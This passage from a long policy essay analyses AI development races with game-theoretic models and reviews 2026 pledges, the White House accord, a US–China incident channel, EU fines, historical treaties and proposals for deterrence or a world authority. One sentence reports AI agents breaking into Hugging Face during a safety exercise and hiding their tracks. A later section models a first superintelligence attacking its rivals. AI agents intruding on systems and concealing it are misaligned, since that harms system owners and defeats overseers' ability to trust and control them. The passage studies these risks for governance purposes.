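| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding rivals does much more harm here than adding players does in a public goods game. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, the alignment needed for complete safety is 1 − μ/n. When μ = 1, this is 0.5 for two teams and 0.8 for five. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so it has less to lose by making its project dangerous.

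### A dilemma, a stag hunt or neither

Other models suggest that the race is a dilemma only at some levels of risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two developers who are each either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. Without a disaster, an unsafe player earns 121.6 against a safe one and 68 against another unsafe one. A disaster leaves an unsafe player with nothing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* works out where the equilibria change, and the same payoffs show which game the players are in:

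| Risk of disaster from unsafe play | Unsafe player's payoff against a safe one | Unsafe player's payoff against an unsafe one | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Both players prefer racing to mutual safety |
| 30% | 85.1 | 47.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | Stag hunt |
| 95% | 6.1 | 3.4 | Safety pays whatever the other player does |

The game changes when the risk of disaster reaches about 13%, 51.5% and 92.1%. At a 10% risk, the two players have no dilemma, but bystanders still have a problem because they share in the disaster but not the prize.

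*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about a ban on superintelligence, describes a similar range of games between states. The outcome depends mainly on how bad governments think losing control of such a system would be, compared with the benefit of winning, but also on how far apart the two states are. Each is most tempted to race when they are almost level. When one has a clear lead, it may pause for fear of a catastrophe while the other races to catch up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban, but the model also allows for a race that nobody will stop.

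*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because each would suffer it whether it moved first or waited, so the loss doesn't affect the choice. The disagreement is over whether one party can lower the risk by holding back. If a rival will build the same dangerous system a month later, a state that waits gives up the prize and suffers the disaster anyway.

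A leader can lower the risk in Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms there choose their speed continuously, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a slower speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own progress and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. If λ measures the danger of racing, the results are:

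- Below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and keeping pace with safety research is not.
- Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

One of their examples has a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A firm with a small lead expects 0.345 if it races. If it slows down and lets its rival catch up, it expects 0.370 if the rival then slows down too and 0.340 if the rival races on. It should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will too. The leader risks little because it can start racing again as soon as the rival does. Nobody has measured these rates for real companies, so the 17% is only an illustration of how little trust may be enough.

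However, the leader must be able to see what its rival is doing. If progress stays hidden until a firm releases a product, the firm can build a lead before anyone responds. With the same rates and a constant risk, pacing stops being an equilibrium if that hidden lead would raise the firm's profit by more than about 84%. Fudenberg and Koh see this as a reason to let outside evaluators follow research inside the companies.

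Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. A leader who learns that a rival is close can only choose a lower safety level. Firms that keep adjusting can use the same information to punish a rival that speeds up. Faster detection can still backfire, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can never restart, so a firm that would quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to let the rival stop first. If each firm doubts too strongly that the other is rational, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

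### The promises of 2026

AI developers and governments entered 2026 with some rules already in place and added others during the year. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens to a party that breaks them:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026 | Mainly the company itself | Loss of reputation |
| Promises to admit outside evaluators, September | The evaluators | Exposure |
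| White House accord, September | Auditors that the companies hire | None |
| US–China dialogue, September | Each government reports its own incidents | None |
| EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | European Commission | Fines and limits on sales |

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all leading developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

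That reasoning is sound in a prisoner's dilemma. In the table of unsafe play, at a risk of 30%, a developer who stays safe against an unsafe rival earns 5.4 instead of 47.6. A promise to pause if rivals also pause, like the conditional cooperation of successful players in repeated games, would be easier to keep. But the original pledge was also weak because Anthropic, which made it, could rewrite it. The company had issued three further versions by 26 May. The February version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Reviewers can make a breach easier to detect but cannot punish it.

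*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories were asking for an enforcer, or at least for the tools one would need. The letter did not commit any company to slow down.

Amodei took up the phrase in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. Admitting evaluators is a sensible first step for companies that don't trust each other, because it requires them to give up much less than pausing would and makes a later promise to pause easier to verify. The evaluators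 can report that a company is racing, but someone else has to act on that report.

Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. The theory gives a basis for this worry, because two firms that agree to hold back a product may be reducing a danger or forming a cartel, as the language-model firms did when they divided a market between them. Competition law could forbid the agreement in either case. An outsider would have to confirm that the companies were limiting dangerous development and still competing on everything else.

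President Trump took a lighter approach on 29 September, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check the controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government auditor and no single testing method.

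The companies later added deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, agreeing to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Deadlines help because anyone can see whether a company has met them. But an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and the White House announced no penalty for a company that ignores a bad report. The accord also includes no request to slow down, though it states that its measures might later become law.

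### A hotline between rivals

The United States and China agreed at a September summit to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his remarks.

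A hotline is most useful when neither government wants a conflict but an accident could start one. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their tracks. If agents like these broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would need to learn quickly that Washington had not ordered an attack. Two players who retaliate for every defection face the same problem, because a mistaken defection can start a conflict that neither wants.

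The channel still lacks some basic parts. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that current relations allow, because the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Even faithful use of the channel would not stop a government that wants to race.

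### What a European fine deters

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and then pays the full amount, the expected fine is €300 million, which deters only breaches worth less than that. Deterring a breach worth €500 million would require an 83% chance of detection, and even certain detection would not deter one worth €1 billion.

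The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Suppose the company makes €2 billion a year in profit in Europe and would lose one year's access. With a €600 million fine added, a breach could cost it €2.6 billion, so a 50% chance of detection would deter breaches worth up to €1.3 billion. Losing the market also limits how long the company can profit from the breach, whereas after a fine alone it could continue the breach.

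This power has the same limit as that of the judge at the Champagne fairs, who had no hold over merchants willing to leave for good. A company will not accept a penalty that exceeds the value of staying in the European market. If it expects to win a race worth many times its European profits, it may leave, or develop its most dangerous models elsewhere and not offer them in Europe. Banning a leading model would also hurt European customers, so the company may doubt that the Commission would do it. The AI Act can make companies compete more safely for European business, but it can't end a race between the United States and China.

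### Thirteen states and an empty treasury

American states faced a similar problem under the Articles of Confederation, their first constitution, in force from 1781 to 1789. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone. In October 1781, during the War of Independence, it asked them for $8 million. By the end of 1783, it had received just under $1.5 million. A request for $3.8 million in 1786 brought in $663, according to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson.

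All the states benefited when Congress paid its soldiers and its debts, but each saved money by leaving the others to pay. They also struggled to create an enforcer, because changing the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen to agree. Rhode Island blocked a 5% import duty in 1782, and New York held out against a revised version a few years later.

The Constitution got around this by taking effect once nine states ratified it. It also let Congress tax individuals directly, so Congress could collect money from an importer without having to coerce a state. The new government raised about $4.4 million by the end of 1791, nearly all of it from customs duties. Rhode Island stayed out until May 1790, when it ratified by two votes, less than two weeks after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

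This is the clearest historical support for Tegmark's second step, in which parties do better by giving some power to a higher level. But the comparison with today's great powers makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the states had just fought a war on the same side and kept elections, courts and their own militias as checks on Congress. They also gave up more than money, since the federal government fought the eleven states that tried to leave in 1860 and 1861 until they came back.

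### Trade limits that make joining pay

Nearly two centuries after Rhode Island's vote, governments used the threat of lost trade to protect the ozone layer, this time with no common government above them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production of chemicals that damage the layer, and its members agreed to stop trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett argues that these trade limits changed countries' incentives, because each new member made it more costly to remain outside.

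Suppose a country pays 3 to join and gains 1 from its own reductions. It loses 2 overall, so it would rather let others act. But if an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for each country that has joined, joining is better than staying out once more than four others are members. The trade limit turns a public goods game into a stag hunt, as a fine on people who didn't fund the enforcer did in the laboratory. To reduce the risk of going first, the treaty's designers had it take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Richer members later set up a fund to help poorer ones pay. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

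Some countries had little incentive to defect. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by making the cuts even if no other country did, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Chemical companies also developed substitutes. Cheating was possible but could be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

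Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for a similar rule in AI, because few companies can make them and large AI projects need a great many. Members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that rejected inspections. But a trade limit persuades a country to join only if joining lifts it. The United States already restricts chip exports to China to stay ahead. It would have to offer China access to chips in return for restraint, which would strengthen its main rival. The threat also weakens as China learns to make its own chips. Secret software research would also be harder to detect than the use of a banned chemical, which leaves traces in the atmosphere.

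### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also punish one another directly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to using AI for world domination would sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert interference, then launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them. If every state expects this, none gains by trying to dominate the others.

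Peer punishment between governments is attractive because states already have many of the tools and don't need to trust each other or hand power to anyone. But it has the familiar weaknesses. The state that attacks bears the burden and the risk of war, while others are protected without contributing. The attacker must also act on imperfect evidence.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded, and 30 if it sabotaged the project, including the risk of retaliation. It should attack once it thinks the project's chance of success is above 30%. At that point, the project is probably still harmless. If the loss from sabotage is 80, the state waits until it is 80% sure the project will succeed, and by then it may be too late. A rival can increase the attacker's loss by hiding or fortifying its data centres, but this also makes its intentions look worse.

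Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to state in advance what they would attack, build data centres far from cities and allow more inspection. These measures would make the threat of attack safer and more accurate, and would move states some way towards a formal agreement. Nobody gains enough power under this system to rule the world, but people in weaker countries might find that two or three great powers decide which AI systems they may build.

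### An authority with an off switch

Several proposals would replace mutual sabotage with an international authority that inspects data centres and can shut down dangerous projects. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) calls for a ban of about 20 years on superintelligence, enforced through international oversight. Such an authority could track advanced chips, check what companies use them for and punish only the offender, as a court does when it replaces a feud.

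Other treaties give reason for caution about inspection. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the convention banning biological weapons and secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built a bomb. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips, so a limit that only a few projects reach today could miss many dangerous projects later.

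Members also have to decide who can use the off switch. Suppose that five states control it. When a project is dangerous, each votes to stop it with probability 80%, and when a project is harmless, each wrongly does so with probability 10%. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance of stopping a harmless project | Chance of missing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.03% |
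| Three of five | 0.9% | 6% |
| All five | 0.001% | 67% |

A majority rule looks best by a wide margin, but real governments wouldn't vote independently. Allies could vote together to stop a rival's harmless project for commercial gain, and a great power would probably demand a veto over decisions about its own projects. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear activities, with no veto over punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working.

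The fear of tyranny is more serious with a central authority than with mutual sabotage. An authority that could force the United States or China to shut down a project could also coerce any other country. If it relied on its members' armies, the members could restrain it more easily, but the strongest could also ignore it. Genoa's weak governor could keep the peace only while the city's clans were evenly matched, and an AI race could quickly destroy such a balance.

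### One order for the whole world

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes a world with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. This body could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an AI system. Tegmark's world with a single top level has the same structure. The case for such a world follows from the race models. If no rival can overtake the leader, the leader has no reason to cut safety to win. The leader could also stop wars and make every developer pay for the risks it imposes on others.

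Opponents have long doubted that anyone could control such a ruler. Kant warned in 1795 that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism". In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gave a rough guess of 5% for the chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He argued that totalitarian governments have often fallen or softened because of foreign competitors and the examples they set, and that a world government would have no foreign competitors.

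Suppose that any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. With one world government, there is a 10% chance that everybody lives under tyranny. With ten governments that have equal populations and independent risks, the average share of people living under tyranny is still 10%, but the chance that nobody is free falls to one in ten billion. Separate states leave people free countries to flee to and copy, but they also allow the race between states to continue. The choice between one government and many therefore depends on whether a permanent tyranny or a catastrophic race is more likely.

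Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about AI systems themselves. If each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a world with only one has a 90% chance that it doesn't share them. In a world with a hundred, about ten would, and people might also bargain with some of the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that having many is worse for humanity if the systems fight endlessly among themselves.

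They also doubt that anyone will get to choose. In their simplest model, the first system to become powerful attacks the others as soon as it can. It ends up as the only one left if its attack takes less time than its nearest rival's lag plus the time that rival needs to build a defence. With an average lag of 60 days, 6 days to attack and 3 to defend, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days and 30 days to attack, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. On this view, governments that want to avoid a single ruler should keep the leading projects close together and make defence easier. But Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to take the greatest risks when the race is close.

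Advanced AI also weakens the restraint Hume relied on, a ruler's dependence on the governed. A government with reliable AI soldiers, police and officials would need far fewer people to carry out its orders. People who want a world authority would therefore have to limit its powers before it has such a force, while its members can still refuse.
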